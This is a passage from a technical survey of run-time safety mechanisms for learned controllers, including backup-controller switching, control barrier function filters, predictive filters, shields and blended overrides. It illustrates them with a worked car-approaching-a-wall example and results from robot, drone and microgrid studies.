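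For obstacle avoidance, Desai and colleagues chose the largest release set that their proof allows, so the backup could return control as soon as the drone left the states that trigger a takeover. The policy was then guaranteed only one monitoring period of control. For the battery, they left a wide gap between the conditions for takeover and release. The backup landed the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and returned control only once the battery was above 85%. This prevents rapid switching, but the drone has to recharge before it can continue.

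Phan and colleagues tested a backup controller on a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The backup took over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than the rover's braking distance plus 21 cm. It returned control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 81 cm away, a fixed distance that allowed for the longest possible braking distance and several steps at top speed. After stopping, the backup turned the rover in random safe directions until it found that much room. The backup took over on 456 of 10,000 trips and drove for an average of about 16 seconds on those trips, longer than the average trip under the neural network alone, which lasted about 14 seconds.

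The paper's general version of this condition requires the state to be far enough from every state in which the backup would take over. The printed formula uses the largest distance to those states (sup), but it should use the smallest (inf), because one nearby takeover state is enough to cause another switch.

A minimum dwell time is easier to implement, since the backup stays in charge for a fixed time after each takeover. Yang and colleagues used one on their real robot, where looking ahead would have taken too much computing. The recovery controller ran for one second each time, which limits takeovers to about one per second, but every false alarm also interrupts the learned policy for at least a second. The robot didn't fall in 45 minutes of learning an efficient walk or in 29 minutes of learning the catwalk. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs.

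A dwell time does not depend on the state at release. In the car example, a one-second minimum for the backup would change nothing, because the backup already brakes for that long before the pointless burst of acceleration. A minimum time for the policy would be dangerous, because it would prevent a necessary takeover.

Damare and colleagues used the barrier certificate for the release as well. Their reverse-switching condition is

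*h*(*x*) ≥ *m*η|*ḣ*(*x*)|,

combined with a requirement that the state will stay within its operating limits for *m* steps. Their text joins the two requirements with "or", but the formula joins them with "and", which is what the purpose requires. At its present rate of change, *h* would then need at least *m* control periods to reach zero. In the simplest microgrid, the backup stayed in charge for an average of 7, 11 and 16 steps with *m* = 2, 3 and 4. In the most complex one, it stayed for 8, 14 and 19. Each increase in *m* therefore cost four to six more steps, or less than 0.02 s.

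They regard the release condition as affecting only performance, but in the car example it can also affect safety. Full braking keeps *h* constant, so the condition holds immediately if *ḣ* is computed under the backup's action. The published switching logic then returns control to the policy without checking the action it proposes at that step. After 0.1 s of braking, the car would therefore execute +1 at 1.8 m/s and leave the safe set.

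Phan and colleagues rule this out by allowing release only in states where no action would trigger a takeover. Another remedy is to use the fastest rate at which any action could reduce *h*, which is 4*v* for the car. With *m* = 2, the backup would then brake the car to 0.4 m/s before releasing it. Damare and colleagues mention a similar, stricter condition but did not use it because it might keep the backup in control for too long.

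### Taking longer over the release than over the takeover

An override must switch to the backup quickly, but it can take longer to decide when to switch back, because the backup keeps the system safe in the meantime. Luo and colleagues therefore use a different method for each decision. For the switch to the backup, a small neural network estimates each controller's speed and risk of collision, and the override picks the controller with the better score. For the switch back, a tree search simulates many possible futures, with changes in weather, traffic and sensor failures, and subtracts a penalty for frequent switching. The penalty applies only to switching back, because discouraging switches to the backup could cause a crash. A further rule forbids switching back at intersections, at roundabouts and during lane changes.

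The search took 0.94 seconds on average with 500 simulated futures. Compared with an override that used the quick score in both directions, it reduced the average number of releases per trip from 4.5 to 2.4 downtown and from 4.7 to 3.0 on the freeway. It also shortened the freeway trip from 427 seconds to 362, but lengthened the downtown trip from 129 seconds to 152.

The benefit was clearer when one of the car's cameras was permanently covered. The override with the search failed to finish 6 of 120 trips, and the override with the quick score failed to finish 33. Looking further ahead seems to matter most when the policy's problem will not go away by itself.

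These results carry no safety guarantee. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their learned method is not verifiable, although designers could add a verified takeover test. They leave the idle controller switched off to save computing power, so it has to warm up before it can drive. A backup that starts this way needs a larger takeover margin because the warm-up adds to the delay.

### Retraining the policy while the backup drives

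The learned policy can keep training while the backup controller is in charge. In the Neural Simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues, the policy continues to propose actions, and the system simulates one step of each instead of executing it, then uses the result for training. An action that would take the system out of the recoverable region receives a large penalty, and any other action receives a reward based on its progress on the task. This training is meant to keep the policy from repeating its mistake when it regains control.

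For the rover, the penalty was 20,000 points and reaching the target earned 10,000. The 456 trips with a takeover provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without an override, ending a trip as soon as the network proposed an action that would have triggered a takeover.

| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
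|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips ended by an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Trips that ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Trips that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than continuing the original training for another 3 million steps, probably because the updates concentrated on places where the network had trouble. The obstacles were in the same positions during training and testing, so the table doesn't show how well the improvement would carry over to a new course.

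A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup can only switch the insulin pump off, because no controller can remove insulin the patient has already received. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

If the network is retrained while the backup is in control, a longer intervention gives it more training. Damare and colleagues searched 100,000 starting states of each microgrid for small changes to the network's input that would make it break the voltage limit, and found between five and eight per microgrid. The override prevented a violation in every case. They then retrained the network during the takeovers. With *m* = 2, it remained vulnerable to some of the altered inputs, but with *m* = 3 or 4, when the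 stricter release condition kept the backup in control for longer, it handled all of them. With so few altered inputs, this is only weak evidence for longer interventions.

### A backup that nobody has verified

All the proofs so far require a backup controller that engineers have shown to be safe, and for many machines nobody has built one. The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues removes this requirement by checking plans instead of controllers. The system always stores one plan, a sequence of commands that the monitor has already found to be permanently safe and whose last command, such as "stay parked", can continue forever.

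At each step, the policy proposes a command and the backup turns it into a complete plan that begins with this command. The monitor simulates the new plan. If the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan and the system executes the policy's command. If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan. The system therefore always has a safe plan, even when the policy and the backup are both wrong, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one.

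For the car, the new plan would be to accelerate for 0.1 s and then brake. In simulation, the car hits the wall under this plan, so it follows its stored plan instead. If the stored plan was to brake from this point on, the car executes −1, as before.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s that flew towards each other from points around a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks trained to keep two aircraft apart and adapted to larger groups. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone. With plan checking and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. Four aircraft were safe either way, but with plan checking they flew straighter routes, and their closest pass was 1,600 feet instead of 5,342. With 15 aircraft, the closest pass was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft circled one another as if at a roundabout.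 Half a foot of margin was enough because the monitor's model matched the simulated aircraft. Real aircraft would need an allowance for wind and measurement errors.

Control returns to the policy as soon as a new plan passes the check, without hysteresis or a dwell time. This wastes little time but does nothing to prevent frequent switching. In a test with 12 simulated robots crossing a circle, the monitor rejected the new plan 10 times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart; the minimum allowed was 1.7.

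### Several backups

A fast backup controller may recover quickly but only from a small region, while a slower one can recover from further away. Jäger and colleagues gave their delivery robot one of each, with target speeds of 1.5 and 1.0 m/s. The policy keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state, so it can operate across both recoverable regions. If neither could, the backup that most recently passed this test takes over.

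During a recovery, the override can switch from the slower backup to the faster one once the faster one's region contains the predicted state. It never switches in the other direction during the same recovery, so it cannot alternate rapidly between the two backups. The policy regains control when the robot's position and heading errors lie inside an ellipse around the path. Inside this ellipse, the active backup provably pulls the robot back towards the path, whatever the curvature.

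They also tried different values of a hysteresis factor that shrinks the ellipse, but these had no systematic effect on how closely the robot followed its path. They attribute this to the recoverable regions being much larger than the ellipse, so takeover and release are already separated.

To test the switching, they reversed the steering commands of the main controller for three seconds in each of 1,000 simulated runs per configuration.

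| Backup controllers | Average deviation from the path at takeover | Average recovery time | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 0.406 m | 2.82 s | 0.982 m |
| Faster only | 0.392 m | 2.34 s | 0.964 m |
| Both | 0.439 m | 2.46 s | 0.967 m |

With both backups, the robot could stray a few centimetres further from the path before a backup took over from the main controller, and recovery was almost as fast as with the faster backup alone. The robot stayed within 1 m of the path in every run.

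Having two backups also introduced a new kind of failure on the real robot. When the monitor predicted 10 control periods ahead, the robot stayed within the limit in every test with either backup alone, but with both it broke the limit three times in 43 interventions, with a largest deviation of 1.11 m. The violations happened when the override switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Predicting 15 periods ahead prevented them but made the override take over earlier.

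Finally, Jäger and colleagues let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track. They had trained the network on recordings of a person steering the robot, and they set the monitor to predict 12 periods ahead. Over three runs, the backups took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track, where jumps in the planned path triggered the backups. The robot never strayed more than 0.41 m from its path.

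## Correcting the proposed action as little as possible

The switching rule can only choose between the policy's action and the backup's. A minimal-correction filter considers every action the machine can take and executes the one closest to the proposal that keeps the system in the safe set. Let *u*ₚ be the proposed action, *U* the set of possible actions and *x*⁺(*u*) the state that action *u* would produce by the next step. The filter solves

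minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² over *u* in *U*, subject to *x*⁺(*u*) being in the safe set.

If the proposal passes the test, the distance is zero and the filter leaves it unchanged.

The car is 2 m from the wall and moving at 1.9 m/s. After 0.1 s at acceleration *a*, its distance would be 1.81 − 0.005*a* and its speed 1.9 + 0.1*a*. It could still stop if 2(1.81 − 0.005*a*) ≥ (1.9 + 0.1*a*)², which simplifies to *a*² + 39*a* ≤ 1. The largest acceleration that satisfies this is about +0.026, so the car nearly coasts, while the switching rule would brake fully.

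That step uses up all 19.5 cm of spare distance. The car is then on the edge of the safe set and must brake fully for the next 1.9 s, stopping with its bumper at the wall. This leaves almost no margin for error. The exact solution is 0.0256, and rounding it up to 0.026 puts the car outside the safe set by 0.07 mm. If the brakes were 1% weaker than the model assumes, the car would hit the wall at about 0.19 m/s.

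### Control barrier functions

Designers can make the filter act earlier with a control barrier function. This is a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, like the car's *h* = 2*d* − *v*², combined with a limit on how fast *h* may fall. Suppose the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes the motion without control and *g* the effect of the control. The filter then accepts an action only if

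∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under action *u*. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and α(*h*) is often a constant times *h*. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge, more slowly closer in, and not at all at the edge. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a condition on the edge alone would be impractical because the edge has no volume.

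The condition is linear in *u*, so finding the permitted action closest to the proposal is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. For the case with one condition and no limits on the control, Chen and colleagues give a formula for the answer. If the proposal satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter shifts it in the direction that raises *h* most efficiently, just far enough to satisfy the condition.

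For the car, with α(*h*) = α*h*, the condition becomes *a* ≤ α*h*/(2*v*) − 1. The table shows what the filter does with a proposal of +1 at the car's present state.

| α (per second) | Executed acceleration | Spare stopping distance after 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | 17.6 cm |
| 5 | −0.49 | 9.9 cm |
| 10 | +0.03 | −0.1 mm |
| 20 | +1 (unchanged) | −19.5 cm |

A smaller α makes the filter brake earlier and keep more distance. In the last two rows, the car leaves the safe set even though its action satisfied the condition when the filter checked it. The condition limits the rate of change only at that instant, but the car holds each acceleration for 0.1 s. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of such filters when they run on a computer, because they certify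 an action at the start of a control period and typically don't guarantee safety for the rest of it. An engineer therefore has to run the check more often, tighten the condition or test the predicted next state.

### When no action satisfies the condition

The filter also needs some action within the machine's limits to satisfy the condition. With *h* = 2*d* − *v*², full braking always does, because it keeps *h* constant. But this function already accounts for the car's braking limit, and such a function is hard to find for a complicated machine.

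It is tempting to use the distance *d* itself as *h*. Its rate of change is −*v*, which the acceleration does not affect immediately, so the condition says nothing about *a*. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, describe the usual remedy, which is to build a second barrier function from the first. With all constants set to 1, the first condition requires *v* ≤ *d*. Treating *d* − *v* as the new barrier function gives

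*a* ≤ *d* − 2*v* = 2 − 3.8 = −1.8.

The car can only brake at 1 m/s², which is less than the filter's rule requires at this speed, so the rule permits no action, even though the car could stop with 19.5 cm to spare. The filter allowed the car to reach this speed without any sign of a problem, because the first condition still holds (1.9 is less than 2).

Jäger and colleagues warn that filters looking only one step ahead can also reach such a dead end when constraints conflict or when designers add margins for uncertainty. The safety guarantee then no longer holds, just as when the solver fails or finishes late. In theory, a filter with a suitable barrier function needs no backup controller, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend having one ready for this case.

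### Searching for a whole escape route

A predictive safety filter looks further ahead by searching for a complete escape trajectory at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed it in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* to let any reinforcement-learning algorithm run unchanged on a machine with physical limits.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) sets out the standard form. The filter looks for a sequence of *H* actions, starting with *u*₀, that minimises ‖*u*ₚ − *u*₀‖², where *u*ₚ is the policy's proposed action. Every predicted state must obey the constraints, and the last one must lie in a terminal set, a region where a known simple controller can keep the system safe forever. The system executes only *u*₀, and the filter then searches again from the new state.

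If the first search succeeds, every later one has at least one solution, because the filter can take the previous plan, drop the action it has just executed and add one action from the terminal controller at the end. The one-step condition lacked this property, which is called recursive feasibility. To allow for model errors, the filter tracks every state that errors up to a known maximum size could produce.

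This filter searches the possible plans for one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action, whereas the Black-Box Simplex architecture checks a single plan from its backup controller.

For the car, the terminal set could contain all states in which it is stationary or backing away from the wall. A plan of 21 steps then gives the same answer as before, +0.026. With 20 steps, the filter allows the car to coast but not accelerate, and with 19 the car has to brake fully from the start. With 18 or fewer, the filter finds no plan, because the car needs 1.9 s to stop. A horizon that is too short therefore makes the filter conservative or leaves it without a plan, while a longer one requires more computation at every step.

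The guarantee holds only if model errors stay within the assumed bound. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. Under their assumptions, its solutions steer the system back towards states where the original filter works.

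### Removing unsafe choices from a menu

Some policies choose from a short list of actions, such as accelerate, coast or brake. A shield can restrict the list before the policy chooses or correct the choice afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls the first kind of shield preemptive and the second post-posed.

Many policies assign each action a probability and pick at random. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes how a shield changes these probabilities. Let *S*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if action *a* is safe in state *s* and 0 if it is not. If π(*a*|*s*) is the policy's original probability, the new one is

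π(*a*|*s*) *S*(*s*, *a*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the total original probability of the safe actions. Suppose the car's policy gives 70% to full acceleration, 20% to coasting and 10% to full braking. At 2 m from the wall, the shield removes acceleration, and the car coasts with probability 2/3 and brakes with probability 1/3. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over. The method assumes an accurate shield, since a mistaken one can remove the best action from the list.

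A post-posed shield has to replace an unsafe action, and *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) points out that several replacements may be valid. Choosing the one closest to the proposed action may not be straightforward. If a car's policy proposes turning left, for example, it is unclear whether turning right or braking is the smaller change. Ranking the safe actions by the policy's own probabilities avoids this question.

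### Standing still in front of an obstacle

A robot that pushes straight at an obstacle can come to rest there when the filter cancels the push. Mestres and colleagues prove that these resting points do not depend on α or on which suitable barrier function is used to describe a given safe set. An engineer who finds a robot stuck therefore cannot free it by retuning α alone. The resting points do depend on the original controller and on how heavily the filter penalizes changes to each control input.

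For systems with two state variables and a bounded unsafe region, Mestres and colleagues also show that, under their conditions, the number of resting points is odd, 2*l* − 1, and *l* of them are saddles, which a robot leaves after almost any small nudge. A single resting point is therefore a saddle and causes little trouble in practice, but if there are three, one is a trap that draws in nearby trajectories. They give an example with a non-convex obstacle in which a trap exists whichever stabilising controller the engineer chooses.

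Even a single convex obstacle can cause traps in a linear system. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) found this in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* for programs that combine reaching the goal and enforcing safety in one optimisation. They changed the program to avoid resting points on the obstacle's edge.

A filtered system can also circle forever or drift away without limit. Mestres and colleagues show that suitable filter settings can prevent unbounded drift under mild assumptions, and can prevent endless cycles in systems with two state variables. In the joint tuning that removed traps, Chen and colleagues simulated whole trajectories and penalised those that stayed far from the goal. They also ensured at each update that the controller would still reach the goal without the filter.

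### What "closest" measures

Which safe action is closest to the proposed one depends on the units of the controls. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by changing its steering by 0.1 radians or by braking 3 m/s² harder. The filter steers, because 0.1 is less than 3. If the engineer measures steering in degrees, the same steering change is 5.7 and the filter brakes. Designers therefore give each control a weight, but they have to judge which changes matter more, because the safety proof doesn't determine the weights.

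Even good weights measure only the change to the current action. A slight steering correction might make a car miss its exit, while firmer braking would have kept it on its route. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) object to minimal-correction filters in general because the smallest correction at each moment may not give the best result for the task over time.

In their tests on a simulated car, which earns reward for driving in a circle within boundaries, a policy that had learned the task without accounting for the filter earned an average return of 9.0, while one that had learned with the filter in place earned 19.2. The difference shows that small corrections can add up to a large loss when the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter has to change.

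### Whether these filters chatter

Hobbs and colleagues write that minimal-correction filters eliminate chattering, which is true under some conditions. Under others, the filters chatter near the edge of the safe set, which Jäger and colleagues list as a main drawback.

Hobbs and colleagues compare the filter with full switching. When the control can always influence *h* and the filter updates continuously, a small change in the state or the proposal changes the executed action only slightly. In their simulation of a car approaching a wall, the filter reduced the acceleration gradually, whereas the Simplex architecture switched between full acceleration and full braking.

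Jäger and colleagues say that small fluctuations in the state can turn the safety condition on and off. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024), which they cite, explains more specifically that the control has no immediate effect on *h* in some states. The barrier condition then doesn't restrict the action, so the filter passes on whatever the policy proposes and the system carries it out until the next check.

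The example car has this problem whenever it stands still, because the effect of its acceleration on the rate of change of *h* is −2*v*. Suppose it is stationary 1 cm from the wall and the policy proposes +1, which the filter allows. After 0.1 s, the car is 5 mm from the wall at 0.1 m/s and *h* is zero, so the filter applies full braking. The car stops at the wall. Because its speed is zero again, the filter allows another burst of full acceleration, and the car drives into the wall. Testing the predicted next state would have allowed the first burst but blocked the second, preventing the collision.

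Brunke and colleagues show that such states exist on every contour of *h* inside the safe set if the control acts on the system in the same way everywhere and one smooth function describes a bounded safe set. They propose describing the safe set with several functions, chosen so that at least one always restricts the action. They also derive how often the filter must run for the safety proof to hold.

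They tested this on a simulated system with the same equations of motion as the car, under a policy that always pushed towards the edge of the safe set. With one function, the filter chattered and let the system leave the safe set, even at 10,000 updates a second. With two functions, it did neither, and it behaved much the same at 100 updates a second, although the proof no longer applied at that rate. The two filters differed in the same way on a real quadrotor drone. Faster updates alone therefore do not prevent chattering, and a filter that is smooth over most of the safe set can still chatter in the few places where the control has little or no effect on *h*.

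Predictive filters can chatter for another reason. The standard version minimises only the next correction, so it lets the policy approach the boundary until a large correction is necessary. The policy then heads back to the boundary and the cycle repeats. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of the next *M* corrections,

Σ *w*(*j*) ‖π(*x*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ‖², for *j* = 0, …, *M* − 1,

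where π(*x*ⱼ) is the action the policy would propose in the future state *x*ⱼ. They estimate these proposals by running the policy on the filter's model of the machine. On a small Crazyflie drone, looking ten corrections ahead reduced the average swing near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm.

The filter reduces rapid changes in the executed action by intervening earlier, which leaves the policy less freedom near the boundary. A simpler method penalises every rapid change, but it would also alter quick manoeuvres that are safe. Reducing rapid changes matters for safety as well as comfort, because they can make a machine behave in ways its model does not cover.

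### Learning the filter and limiting unavoidable harm

All these methods need a model of the machine or a list of its unsafe actions. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the model and the filter from data. Several networks predict the machine's motion, and strong disagreement among them in a region indicates that the model is unreliable there. The filter treats such regions like failures and keeps the policy out of them. As the machine gathers data, the reliable region grows and the filter allows more actions. In simulations of a two-legged walker and a cart balancing a pole, this reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established safe-learning methods.

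Sometimes no action is safe, as when the example car has already accelerated fully for one period. A filter that selects the closest safe action then has nothing to select, but the choice of action still matters, because the car would crash at about 2.8 m/s if it kept accelerating and at about 0.6 m/s if it braked fully.

FAITH, the method of Zhang and colleagues, covers both cases with one filter. It starts from a harm function ℓ(*s*), which is positive when the machine breaks a safety rule and grows with the severity of the violation. A neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the worst harm that will occur if the machine takes action *a* now and then does everything it can to limit harm. In the ideal case,

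*Q*(*s*, *a*) = max{ℓ(*s*), min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all next actions *a*′},

where *s*′ is the next state. An action is safe if *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0. A second network learns to turn the proposed action *a*ₚ into the action *a* that minimises

‖*a* − *a*ₚ‖² + λ max{0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) + δ},

where δ is a small margin and λ a large weight. If a safe action exists, the harm term can be zero and the first term favours the smallest change. If none exists, the harm term dominates and pulls the action towards the one with the least predicted peak harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact minimiser would exceed the least possible value of *Q* by no more than *D*²/λ, where *D* is the largest distance between any two actions. For the car, *D* is 2, so the excess would be at most 4/λ.

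The first test of FAITH used a system much like the car, which had to stay between two limits although the highest rewards lay beyond them. From starting points where safety was possible, FAITH never broke a limit, and its return was −220.6, against −219.4 for the known best controller. A violation was unavoidable from the start in 350 of the 4,096 test runs, and in those runs FAITH's average peak harm matched the best possible value. The result depended heavily on λ. Halving its chosen maximum still kept 99.99% of runs safe, but cutting the maximum to a quarter kept almost none safe.

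The hardest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of protected areas representing people. The robot walked in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a hand-designed barrier filter that treats the robot as a single moving point surrounded by a safety radius. The table shows two of the barrier filter's settings.

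| Filter | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.7% | 2,362 | 78.6% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH had 2 unsafe runs out of 4,096 and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The barrier filter with α = 1 had about 12 unsafe runs and practically the same return. After a push, FAITH was only about one percentage point safer than the most cautious barrier filter, and its return was 31% lower. FAITH often protected the area by letting the robot fall away from it, which the test did not count as unsafe. The barrier filters corrected the policy used in the unfiltered runs, but FAITH had its own policy, trained together with its filter, so the table does not isolate the effect of the filter.

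In the pushed runs where every method failed, FAITH reduced the robot's average depth of entry into the protected area by 40% compared with no filter. The best barrier filter reduced it by 35%, and results varied widely between runs. The harm function measured only depth, not how hard the robot would have hit someone. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the same controller regained its balance after a light push and fell away from a stack of boxes after a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations and report no failure rates. They also give no formal safety guarantee for the trained system, because both the harm estimate and the filter are approximations.

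## Blending the two actions

A blended override executes a weighted average of the two recommendations. If *u*ₚ is the proposed action and *b* the backup controller's action, the executed action is

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*ₚ + λ*b*.

The weight λ rises as danger nears, shifting control from the policy, which has full control at λ = 0, to the backup, which has full control at λ = 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that switching is the special case in which λ is always 0 or 1.

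For the car 2 m from the wall, the policy's action is +1 and the backup's is −1, so the executed acceleration is 1 − 2λ. The largest safe acceleration there is 0.0256, so λ must be at least about 0.487.

At exactly that weight, the car nearly coasts, as it does with the minimal-correction filter. The two rules agree because the car has only one control, and every acceleration it can produce is a mixture of full acceleration and full braking. With more controls, the rules can differ. If the policy steers towards an obstacle and the backup brakes with the wheels straight, no mixture of the two steers away from the obstacle, even though a slight turn away might be the smallest safe correction.

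A hard switch between the two actions can cause chattering, in which rounding errors push the state back and forth across the boundary of the safe region. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) proposed blending as a heuristic against this. The weight on the safety action, λ, is zero deep inside the safe region and rises linearly to 1 at the boundary, so the state only approaches the boundary gradually.

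Blending also requires less computation. A minimal-correction filter that finds its safe set by simulating the backup must compute both the simulated path and how that path would change with the starting state. According to van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, this means solving *n* + *n*² differential equations at each step for a machine with *n* state variables, or 156 for a drone with 12. Blending needs only the *n* equations for the path.

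### How quickly the weight should rise

A common choice is λ = exp(−η*m*), where *m* is the smallest safety margin along the path that the backup would follow from the present state. The constant η sets how late the backup comes in. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Van Wijk and colleagues present the proof that this is safe. Because the backup keeps the system inside its recoverable region, a blend that becomes pure backup at the region's edge also stays inside, whatever the policy proposes.

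For the car, *m* is the spare stopping distance, now 0.195 m.

| η (per metre) | λ | Executed acceleration | Spare stopping distance after 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.35 | 7.3 cm |
| 3 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 2.7 cm |
| 5 | 0.38 | +0.25 | −4.3 cm |
| 10 | 0.14 | +0.72 | −13.7 cm |

With η at 5 or 10, the car leaves the safe set immediately. With η = 3, it leaves one step later, by about 2 mm, and with η = 2 it stays in the safe set until it stops. The proof, like the barrier condition, covers only continuous updates, and between two updates the car can cross the boundary of the safe set before λ reaches 1.

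The gentler curve reduces performance. With η = 2, the override already cuts full acceleration to 0.73 when the car has a metre to spare. If the backup also keeps pushing away from the wall after the car has stopped, the two commands cancel at λ = 0.5, which for a stationary car is 35 cm from the wall. The car may then never reach a marker closer to the wall than that.

van Wijk and colleagues simulated a system with the same equations of motion and acceleration limits as the car, and the blended controller oscillated near the boundary. Their remedy is to choose, at each moment, the smallest λ that satisfies control barrier conditions along the backup's path, for which they derive a formula. It removed the oscillation and gave the same result as the full minimal-correction filter in this example, with less computation.

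Having the two commands balance each other can also be useful. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), a drone slows as it nears a virtual wall and stops where the operator's command and the backup's cancel. The backup has to push away from the wall, or the drone can get stuck there. According to *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022), this kind of blending has kept a drone inside a virtual fence at more than 100 km/h.

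### When the average of two safe actions is unsafe

Suppose a car is approaching a post in the middle of the road. The policy proposes steering 0.2 radians to the left, and the backup recommends 0.2 radians to the right. Either action would clear the post, since the car only needs to steer at least 0.1 radians to one side. If λ is the weight on the backup's action and left is negative, the blended angle is −0.2 + 0.4λ. Any λ between 0.25 and 0.75 therefore makes the car hit the post, and λ = 0.5 steers it straight at the middle.

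Averaging keeps the steering angle within the range the wheels can reach, because that range has no gaps. But the set of safe steering angles has a gap in the middle, so an average can fall in the gap and be unsafe. In the wall example, the safe accelerations have no gap, since every acceleration from full braking up to 0.0256 is safe.

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) searched in simulation for failures in a robot arm that shares control with a person. It found collisions even when the person steered almost perfectly, because the two inputs, each collision-free on its own, sometimes pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adds that blending is prone to this failure in cluttered scenes. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic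 Environments* (2015) proves that linear blending is suboptimal when either side has several distinct good options, though it works well when the two commands are close together.

In such shared-control systems, the weight λ often depends on how confident the robot is about the person's goal. Tying λ to danger gives more protection, because it reaches 1 while the backup can still steer clear of the post. With this weight, the car would head for the post and swerve late.

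A system can also avoid averaging when the options differ sharply. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained an arbiter for a robot arm that a person steers remotely. The training reward was higher for following the person when the robot's possible routes pointed in clearly different directions, and for following the robot when they agreed. Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, had several behaviours vote on a list of candidate actions, and an arbiter picked one.

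Some commands, such as "up" and "right", cannot be averaged. The 2019 shared-control protocol instead uses the blending weights as the probabilities of choosing each command. For the car, a weight of 0.49 would then mean full acceleration about half the time, so only λ = 1 would rule out a crash.

### AutoSafe

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, designed a blended controller called AutoSafe for policies that keep learning while they run. Its monitor computes a safety margin Δ, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at the boundary. The weight is

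λ = (exp(*p*(1 − Δ)) − 1) / (exp(*p*) − 1).

The sharpness *p* determines how late λ rises. The policy network outputs *p*, a value from 1 to 25, along with its action, and training adjusts both to improve performance.

| Margin Δ | λ at *p* = 1 | λ at *p* = 5 | λ at *p* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
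| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the top of the range, the blend is close to a hard switch. A policy can therefore learn to move back towards switching if the backup reduces its reward too much.

Blending also reduces exploration near danger. A policy that is still learning explores by adding random noise to its actions, and blending multiplies the standard deviation of that noise by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.9, the noise that reaches the motors has a tenth of its original standard deviation.

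The remaining noise calls for a somewhat larger weight. Let μ be the average margin of the policy's proposals, σ the standard deviation of that margin and *M* the margin of the backup's action, with negative margins meaning unsafe actions. If the margin changes linearly between the two actions, the blend has an average margin of (1 − λ)μ + λ*M* and a standard deviation of (1 − λ)σ. Requiring the average to be at least β standard deviations above zero gives the smallest acceptable weight,

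λ* = (βσ − μ) / (*M* − μ + βσ),

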